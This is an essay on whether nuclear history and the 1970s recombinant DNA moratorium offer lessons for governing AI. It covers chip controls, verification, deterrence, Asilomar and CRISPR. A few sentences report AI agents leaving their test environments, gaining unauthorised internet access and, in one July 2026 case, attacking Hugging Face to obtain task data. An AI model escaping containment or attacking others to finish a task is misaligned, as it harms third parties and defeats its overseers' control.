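Some people cite the same years as a warning against winning at all. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, one speaker observes that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. That is true, but the United States was fighting a world war in August 1945, and it used no more bombs in the four years after Nagasaki, while it still had the monopoly. One case can't show whether the monopoly or the war mattered more.

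In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar suggestion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, pointed to the IAEA when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. However, the IAEA grew out of a bargain in which governments would accept limits in return for nuclear technology. An AI agency would need something comparable to offer, but AI companies already sell their models to almost anyone who will pay.

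Supporters of chip control compare the specialised chips needed for advanced AI to the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb, which governments try to control. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed that only states with adequate AI regulation at home should have powerful chips. The Russian text of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, published by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, describes his plan. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) would combine such restrictions with a promise to share the benefits of AI.

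Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state would not try to dominate the world through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure.

Governments could combine some of these proposals, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want deterrence alongside controls on who obtains dangerous AI. But their scheme expects rivals to sabotage any crash programme to build such AI first, and a government that is racing has little reason to let inspectors in. The advice conflicts because each group starts from a different part of nuclear history: the wartime project, the agency of 1957, the export rules, or the standoff between two large arsenals. The choice of case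 settles much of the argument before anyone has compared that case with AI.

### What scholars do with the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and then followed up their reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out works that made no recommendation, engaged too little with a nuclear case, or only wanted existing treaties to cover AI weapons. Hatz sorts the 43 by the problem they address:

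- how a powerful technology emerges and how people first try to control it
- rivalry between states, including races and deterrence
- international agencies and agreements
- safety regulation within a country, where authors also draw on aviation, medicines and finance

Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that much of the literature comparing them isn't trying to copy a nuclear institution. Scholars also use the comparison to borrow concepts, learn what won't work, and widen the range of options that people will discuss. She argues that none of these uses requires the close similarity that copying a policy would.

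Nuclear history is most convincing as a guide to the range of options. American officials once seriously proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium. Someone who proposes an international monopoly on AI chips can cite this to show that governments have considered similar plans before. The precedent doesn't show that the monopoly would work, but it doesn't have to for this purpose.

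Warnings from nuclear history depend on more similarity between the two technologies than Hatz allows. Some warn only that a nuclear measure won't transfer to AI, and these rest on differences, as she says. But scholars also warn against repeating nuclear failures. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise see an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead as unfair. This argument from precedent depends on what caused the failure, and many historians think Stalin would have refused any form of international control. The advice may still be good, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it.

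Borrowed concepts can help people state a disagreement exactly. Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, uses two games that strategists applied to the Cold War. Suppose each of two rivals can either race or hold back. The table ranks the four outcomes for one of them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 4 |
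| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does, so neither will hold back without assurance that the other will too. Rivals who play repeatedly can still reach a stable arrangement, and Kluth thinks Cold War deterrence worked that way. In Chicken, the worst outcome is that both race. A player who is sure the other will race does better to hold back, but each has a reason to appear reckless so that the other gives way. Kluth finds Chicken the better fit for AI, because if both sides race the result could be extinction, and neither side fully controls what happens.

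The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in whether losing the race is worse than both sides racing. A government that expected a race to end in catastrophe for both sides would hold back even if its rival did not, whereas one that feared losing more would keep racing. Nuclear strategy provides terms for describing this disagreement, but only evidence about AI can show which outcome would be worse.

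Nuclear concepts also depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. Mutual assured destruction deters an attack, which everyone would notice, by threatening retaliation, whereas "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" has to deter a research project, which rivals might not notice, by threatening to strike before it succeeds. The closer nuclear precedents are preventive strikes, such as Israel's on Iraq and Syria or those by Israel and the United States on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both do, so the proposal has less historical support than its name suggests.

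Hatz's selection criteria also limit what her review can establish. A scholar who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful for AI would probably not have written a work that met them. Her review therefore shows how people use the comparison, but not how often it improves their advice.

### Where critics think the comparison fails

Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), make three objections to that framework. AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important political use of fission is a weapon. AI also has no essential input that governments can restrict as they can restrict plutonium. Finally, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude bomb changes its strategic position, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with its performance.

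They allow one exception to this last point. A breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This explains much of their disagreement with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose deterrence scheme assumes an advantage so decisive that rivals would commit sabotage to prevent anyone from gaining it. If AI brings only gradual gains, rivals have no obvious moment to strike and much less reason to. A government has to decide which of these futures it expects before it chooses a nuclear precedent.

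Klyman and Piliero add that private companies dominate AI. In 2023, they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two. AI controls would therefore have to bind companies that profit from spreading their products, whereas nuclear controls mostly had to bind states, which already owned the weapons and many of the plants.

They also argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military uses, because a country can run reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. With AI, the same system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The contrast is real, but they exaggerate how sharp the nuclear line is. Commercial plants separate plutonium for reactor fuel, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a reactor meant for peaceful research. Still, nuclear inspectors have certain stages of production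 to watch closely, and nobody has found an equivalent stage for AI.

Some critics want a different comparison. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability, to follow the path of other innovations that have no direct physical force. In CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, Stanford researchers suggest comparing AI with nuclear winter, the delayed cooling of the climate that could follow a nuclear war, rather than with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. They argue that comparing it with an attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

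Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that AI is "not a weapon at all", a claim that is harder to make now. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task. The episode shows that a general-purpose system can carry out an attack even if nobody built it as a weapon, though it doesn't make AI a nuclear weapon or refute the point about general use.

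### Uranium and chips

Of the proposals, chip control depends most directly on a physical similarity, so it is the easiest to test. Under Bartha's conditions, the test is to identify what made control of nuclear material work, to the extent that it did, and check whether chips share those features.

| | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radioactive, and bomb material needs large plants | Not radioactive, and easy to smuggle |
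| Supply | Ore in many countries, few plants that can make bomb material | A few firms dominate design, manufacture and machinery |
| Substitutes | None for fissile material in a bomb | Older chips and more efficient software |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | A trained model copies like any other file |

Breaches of nuclear controls are easier to detect than breaches of controls on AI chips. Klyman and Piliero point out that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies watch the few states that might do it. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), who support controls on computing power, accept that chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls.

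Supply is the one respect in which chips may be easier to control than uranium. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. General Groves forecast a long American nuclear monopoly, counting on a similar hold over high-grade uranium, but he never got it. Later controls focused on equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium because ore was too widespread. ASML's machines are probably more like that equipment than chips are.

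AI Frontiers expects this concentration to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up and export controls give them more. Groves's mistake is a reason to take that prediction seriously, since officials who think they control an essential supply tend to overestimate how long that control will hold a rival back.

Substitution is the bigger problem in the long run. Better algorithms can produce the same AI performance from less computing power, whereas better software can't remove a bomb's need for a minimum amount of fissile material. A computing threshold that covers every dangerous project today could therefore miss many in a few years, even if nobody smuggles chips. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, which would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

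The largest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that someone who obtains a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, while a state that obtains a bomb has only one. Klyman and Piliero note that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by training it further. Sastry and colleagues likewise see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, and think such releases could undermine controls on hardware. But copies still need chips to run, so controlling hardware can limit how widely someone uses a stolen model, even though it can't get the model back.

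Some nuclear-style controls still make sense under these conditions. Export controls on the newest chips, and on the machines that make them, can delay a competitor. Horowitz and Kahn accept this and say the question is how to use the time. Governments can also monitor who is building the most capable models, as long as that takes very large numbers of chips. Physical and digital security matters much more for model weights than for nuclear technology, because a leak is permanent.

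Nuclear non-proliferation tries to keep a capability from most states indefinitely. That aim doesn't carry over to AI, because chip controls can mostly affect who gets a capability first and how much of it they can use.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that the parties were keeping it. In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and was fairly optimistic about verifying AI agreements. As Hatz summarises his argument, negotiators could reduce the problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled. They would need to concentrate on things they can check, particularly chips, and to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

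A simple balance shows both the promise and the difficulty. Inspectors could adapt the safeguards equation to hardware:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips found in declared places − chips destroyed

Accounting for chips would be more exact than accounting for nuclear material. A large plant may be unable to measure its plutonium to within several bombs' worth, but chips are separate objects that inspectors can count. Diverted plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, while a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its declared location. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

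Negotiators can make verification easier by choosing what to limit. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) begins its warnings for AI with the early 1963 dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests, after which negotiators settled for banning only the tests that each side could detect from outside. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) similarly suggest limiting specific military AI capabilities that both sides want to avoid and can verify. In another study that Hatz covers, Hickey (2024) draws on the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that later inspectors have something to look for.

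Inspectors could also examine the companies themselves. A separate AI Frontiers commentary, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies without needing futuristic technology. This seems technically plausible, but, as in 1946, thorough inspection would also show a rival where to strike. Auditors with full access would learn trade secrets and what a saboteur needs to know. Threatening sabotage as a deterrent could therefore make it harder to agree on verification.

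Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology without a treaty. The United States shared permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that each side would be glad for the other to have. Jeffrey Ding (2024) found that sharing complex technologies of this kind requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. On this account, a simple safety practice would be much easier to share than a method that depends on the inner workings of a leading model.

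### The nuclear record is worse than it looks

Most of these arguments depend on the assumption that nuclear governance succeeded. The *Foreign Affairs* article disputes this with a useful account of non-proliferation. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons. Minval Politika's text concludes that the regime could do little against determined states that could withstand outside pressure.

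In these cases, much of the pressure came from a superpower that could offer protection or threaten to withdraw it, so it is hard to credit an agency or a treaty with the result. An "IAEA for AI" would copy the inspectors without the alliances that helped make countries cooperate with them. Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They see no such shared understanding about AI yet.

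Luck also helped the superpowers avoid nuclear war, so copying their conduct would not guarantee the same result. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When a U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off from Alaska to protect it from Soviet pursuit. A paper on international security from OpenAI calls the early Cold War perhaps the closest parallel to AI's effect on world politics, and acknowledges its close calls and "great degree of luck".

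*Foreign Affairs* also argues that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Its reasoning, according to Digi24's Romanian report *„Norocul se poate epuiza". Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, is that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have left their test environments and gained unauthorised internet access, but these incidents have caused no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. The article says the world can't risk waiting for something worse. Nuclear history suggests a further reason not to wait, since even Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement on international control.

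### Responsibility at home

LaRoche and Panda, two nuclear-policy specialists, argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. In her article, Gibbons deals mostly with domestic governance and compares how governments and companies handle dangerous decisions.

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Many Americans dislike giving one person so much power, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in AI companies, whose heads decide when to release models that others might use to cause great harm. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach the president, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while a company's chief executive answers to investors. Gibbons concludes that rules should cover every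 developer, because goodwill isn't enough.

Gibbons also compares how the two fields keep control of what they build. American nuclear doctrine requires "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and impossible to use without authorization. AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as possible. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, developers should treat them with the same care as nuclear weapons, and she doubts whether they can. In the near term, she asks for stricter test environments and suggests that it may be necessary to delay the release of more capable models and strictly limit AI systems that improve themselves.

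In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, makes a similar argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that the most powerful AI may be starting to resemble nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon. Daalder replies that governments don't let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, so it makes no sense to leave AI almost unregulated.

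Gibbons and Daalder are asking for consistency, which relies less on history than a prediction does. Someone who says that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons should accept correspondingly strict controls, whether or not chips resemble uranium. The argument has little force against people who reject the premise, such as Horowitz and Kahn. It also doesn't show which controls would work.

The civilian nuclear industry may be a better guide to conduct over AI than nuclear weapons are. The works on domestic safety are among the more optimistic in Hatz's review. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose requiring AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as modern nuclear safety regulation does. Other authors want an independent regulator with enough expertise to challenge companies, and a duty to report accidents and near misses. Trout (2024) examines nuclear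 liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits what it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

A country can adopt such measures without waiting for a rival, and they don't depend on AI having a scarce ingredient. But they require agreement on what counts as safe, which is difficult for a product with so many uses. Horowitz and Kahn would therefore rely more on existing bodies and on standards like those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero want governments to require risk assessments before a company releases an advanced system, as they do for dangerous biological research.

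## What can be learned from the pause on recombinant DNA and the rules that followed?

The rules for dangerous biological research, which some writers want to adapt for AI, grew largely out of a dispute among molecular biologists in the 1970s. Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece out of one organism's DNA and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Soon after this became possible, some of the scientists who had developed the technique asked their colleagues to agree to a moratorium, or temporary halt, on certain uses of it. The biologists put off those experiments but kept publishing, whereas Szilárd had wanted physicists to go on studying fission and keep the results to themselves.

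### The 1974 letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted his colleagues and postponed that step, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

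By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to lead the study.

The result was a public letter of July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

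- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or to DNA from other viruses

They also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, was to set up an advisory committee, and an international meeting would follow early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that their requests might prevent some worthwhile research.

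### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, some 90 of them American and 60 from twelve other countries. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes researchers who were excited by the technique's possibilities but terrified of what they might create by accident.

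The scientists disagreed about how dangerous the work was. One working group proposed elaborate restrictions on experiments with plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, responded by calling for an end to the pause without such restrictions. A group on animal viruses thought that existing precautions for cancer viruses would usually be enough. Its one dissenter, Andrew Lewis of NIH, wanted researchers to wait for safer ways of carrying the DNA, and a day later the group largely agreed with him.

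Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed using bacteria and plasmids deliberately weakened so that anything that escaped from a laboratory would soon die. This "biological containment" would add a safeguard that did not depend on the building or on everybody's good behaviour.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described how courts might hold them liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish with an agreement of their own. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter that started the pause. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

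The agreement allowed most work to resume, provided that the precautions matched the estimated risk as closely as possible, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so standards should start high and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments still had to wait, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins.

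### The guidelines and how NIH enforced them

The NIH advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. According to Maxine Singer, one of the conference organisers, the committee then worked intensively for a year and a half on the full guidelines, which NIH released on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) noted at the time that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement.

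The guidelines set four containment levels, with stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous work. Talbot describes these levels in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983).

| Level | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
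| P3 | Special equipment, and air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

The guidelines also defined three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with certain approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2 and EK3, scientists altered the strain to make it much less likely to survive outside the lab, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to give NIH data on how well it survived before they could use it. The guidelines set a minimum level of both physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment.

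The NIH guidelines were not laws, and a federal agency could enforce them only on researchers who received federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have covered private companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. From 1980, companies could voluntarily submit their work to NIH.

Cities could still make their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with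 a few added restrictions, and the council agreed.

The Cambridge case is good evidence against the fear that lay people will ban whatever they don't understand. It also counts slightly against the view that the public will reach a very different answer from the scientists. But the board was judging whether research was safe enough for the city, and the scientists had asked themselves much the same question.

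NIH began to relax the rules in December 1978. At a workshop the year before, experts had concluded that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ that causes disease. The revised guidelines lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some. They also opened decisions about the rules to more people. The advisory committee, which had started as 14 scientists, now had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH had to publish it for comment before the committee voted.

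Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without any demonstrated harm. The rules had grown steadily weaker over those years and still no harm was shown, which suggests that most of the experiments were harmless to begin with. Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as director of NIH, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by dangers that failed to appear, because its participants could not have known that they wouldn't. That is fair to the participants, but while the case shows how scientists managed a suspected danger, it gives little idea of how well their rules would have worked against a real one.

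### Why the moratorium held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists universally observed it. Several features of the pause probably made it easier to observe.

The pause lasted only seven months and covered only two kinds of experiment. The 1974 letter called for a halt until the hazards were better understood, which could have taken years, but it also promised a meeting in early 1975 at which scientists would reconsider. The technique was so new that few laboratories could use it. Several of the people who ran those laboratories had signed the letter, so they were giving up their own experiments as well as asking others to. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had not signed, promised to stop work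 he had already begun.

Most of these scientists also depended on NIH for money. It supported much of American molecular biology and some leading European laboratories, including two at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. NIH had not yet made any rules when the pause began, but a scientist who ignored the letter would have had to ask colleagues on its review panels for the next grant.

It is hard to tell which of these mattered most without a second case, but an agreement at NIH from before the moratorium is a partial comparison. Lewis had refused to share some potentially dangerous hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions, and NIH put this condition into a written agreement. A number of researchers broke it. They belonged to the same profession and often had the same funder, so neither was enough by itself. The 1974 pause was more public and harder to break unnoticed,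 because scientists get credit for an experiment only by publishing it.

The pause can be called "universally observed" only for research done in the open, because a government that wanted weapons had no need to publish its work. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, and at about that time their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation that later worked on genetically engineered germs.

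Commercial pressure was also about to grow. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A few years later, scientists making a similar appeal would have been asking companies and their investors to give up money as well as time.

### What the scientists left out

The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the Asilomar agenda. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and society, centre their criticism on this in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They argue that scientists reduced the question to the risk they understood best, the accidental escape of a dangerous organism. Containment solved the problem as the scientists had defined it, and everyone else had to defer to them as the experts. Nobody discussed who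 would own the technology or what it would do to farmers, and nobody from the developing world was there to ask. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

Some biologists had said the same during the conference. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a bigger part in the decision. The letter was signed by geneticists and molecular biologists, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is this model of self-regulation, which people now celebrate and copy, rather than its specific rules.

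In the long fight over genetically modified (GM) crops, protesters destroyed test plots, shoppers boycotted the food, and governments restricted imports. Jasanoff and her co-authors see this fight as a consequence of Asilomar, with the public reopening the questions that the meeting had closed.

This criticism blames the conference for rather too much. Its summary statement warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the methods on a large scale, and the 1976 guidelines barred researchers from deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, so the scientists had postponed the question of crops. American officials later chose to approve GM crops under existing laws, with little further public debate. In Europe, mad cow disease had badly damaged trust in food regulators by the time GM food arrived.

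Defenders of Asilomar reply that its scientists agreed because they kept to a narrow question. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar conference would probably fail on issues involving large commercial interests or deep ethical conflict. Vermeer (2024) gives this some support in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finding that ethics played a substantial part in the later debate on editing human embryos and contributed to the lack of consensus.

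Both sides can be right. Specialists can settle how to handle bacteria in a laboratory more easily than whether people should alter their descendants. But settling the laboratory question gives them no authority to decide the other one, and acting as if it did causes trouble.

### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Scientists had a chance to repeat Asilomar when CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for changing DNA, became available in the 2010s. It let them edit the human germline, making changes that children inherit and pass on. In March 2015 Berg, David Baltimore and others called for restraint. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a child using germline editing until the technique was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" that it was appropriate.

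In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew and did not stop him. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The conditions that favoured the 1974 pause were mostly missing. Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and He Jiankui did not depend on an American funder's goodwill. The Washington condition of a broad societal consensus had no date, and nobody had said how to recognise such a consensus or who would announce it. When some scientists called for a formal global moratorium in 2019, other leading researchers thought it unnecessary and unhelpful. The science academies proposed an international commission, but Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha objected in *Democratic Governance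 of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019) that it would again let scientists set the agenda for everyone.

A norm can still be valuable after someone violates it. Scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost unanimously, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. But the germline case suggests that scientists need governments to enforce their agreements once a technique is widespread.

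A warning published in *Science* in December 2024 is closer to the original model. Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which are like left and right hands. Scientists can already make some of the opposite forms, and might eventually build a whole bacterium from them. In the article, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, as might the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

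This proposal has some advantages that the germline one lacked. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists who made the proposal thought it was at least a decade away. Few groups have the necessary skills, and some of those scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves. The proposal would also still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. But whereas the Asilomar scientists expected the 1974 pause to end once they had better barriers, the scientists warning about mirror life doubted that any barrier would be good enough. They were asking for restraint with no expected end, and no such request has yet been tested by a laboratory coming close to success.

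In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They discussed mirror life, synthetic cells, biological weapons, AI and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory, and the organisers invited people from well beyond molecular biology. The wider agenda and guest list answered some of the complaints about 1975, but the meeting decided much less. Participants issued a series of separate appeals instead of voting on one statement, and no NIH committee was waiting to turn those appeals into rules the next day.

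### GM crops and asbestos as warnings for nanotechnology

People have also used biotechnology as an example of what to avoid. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, attracted large government programmes around 2000. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told a congressional committee in 2003 that public enthusiasm for it could turn to disgust, as had happened with GM food. That year Congress passed a law providing for public discussions, such as citizens' panels, as part of the national research programme.

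The comparison between nanotechnology and GM crops was useful in showing that people should have a say before products are in the shops, but it left out much of what the GM dispute was about. Opponents of GM crops had objected to corporate control of seeds and the lack of choice as well as to possible harm. Many nanotechnologists concluded simply that the public was easily frightened, an attitude the Dutch scholar Arie Rip called "nanophobia-phobia". There was no large backlash against nanotechnology, perhaps because public engagement worked, but stain-resistant trousers and clearer sunscreen were never likely to provoke people as much as altered food.

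The comparison with asbestos was more specific. Asbestos fibres are long, thin and durable, so immune cells fail to engulf them, and years of inflammation can lead to cancer. Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, can have the same shape. In 2008 the toxicologist Craig Poland and colleagues injected different nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long ones caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not.

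Poland and his colleagues tested the analogy between nanotubes and asbestos by experiment, as Franklin had proposed to do for lightning. They kept the causal link between a fibre's shape and the damage it does, and dropped the suggestion that nanotechnology in general was the next asbestos. Their results were more useful than most arguments from precedent because they showed manufacturers and regulators which nanotubes to worry about, though not how much of the material workers would breathe in.

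### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, followed the example of the recombinant DNA conference and brought AI researchers and others to the same location, Asilomar. The participants agreed on 23 principles, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90 percent of them supported. The principles cover research, ethics and long-term risk, and include an appeal to developers not to cut corners on safety to win a race.

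This kept the expert meeting and the search for consensus, but covered almost everything the organisers had left out in 1975. The participants could agree on so much because the principles required little of anyone in particular. They didn't specify any experiments to defer or precautions to take, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken a principle.

The institute's open letter of March 2023 was much closer to Berg's. It called for a pause in the largest AI training runs while developers wrote shared safety protocols.

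| | 1974 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists, several of them leaders in the technique | Thousands of people, few of whom ran a leading AI company |
| What should stop | Two described kinds of experiment | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model |
| For how long | Until scientists understood the hazards better, with a meeting within months | At least six months |
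| Who could enforce it | NIH, through its grants | Governments, if companies did not agree |
| Result | A pause, followed by rules | No leading company paused |

The most important difference was that Berg and Cohen could halt their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the AI letter were asking somebody else to stop. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded a new AI company the same year. There was also no agreed way to measure whether a system under development was "more powerful than GPT-4", and a company that stopped could lose customers to one that carried on. The pauses some AI companies made in 2026 followed incidents or warning signs in their own systems rather than an appeal from outside.

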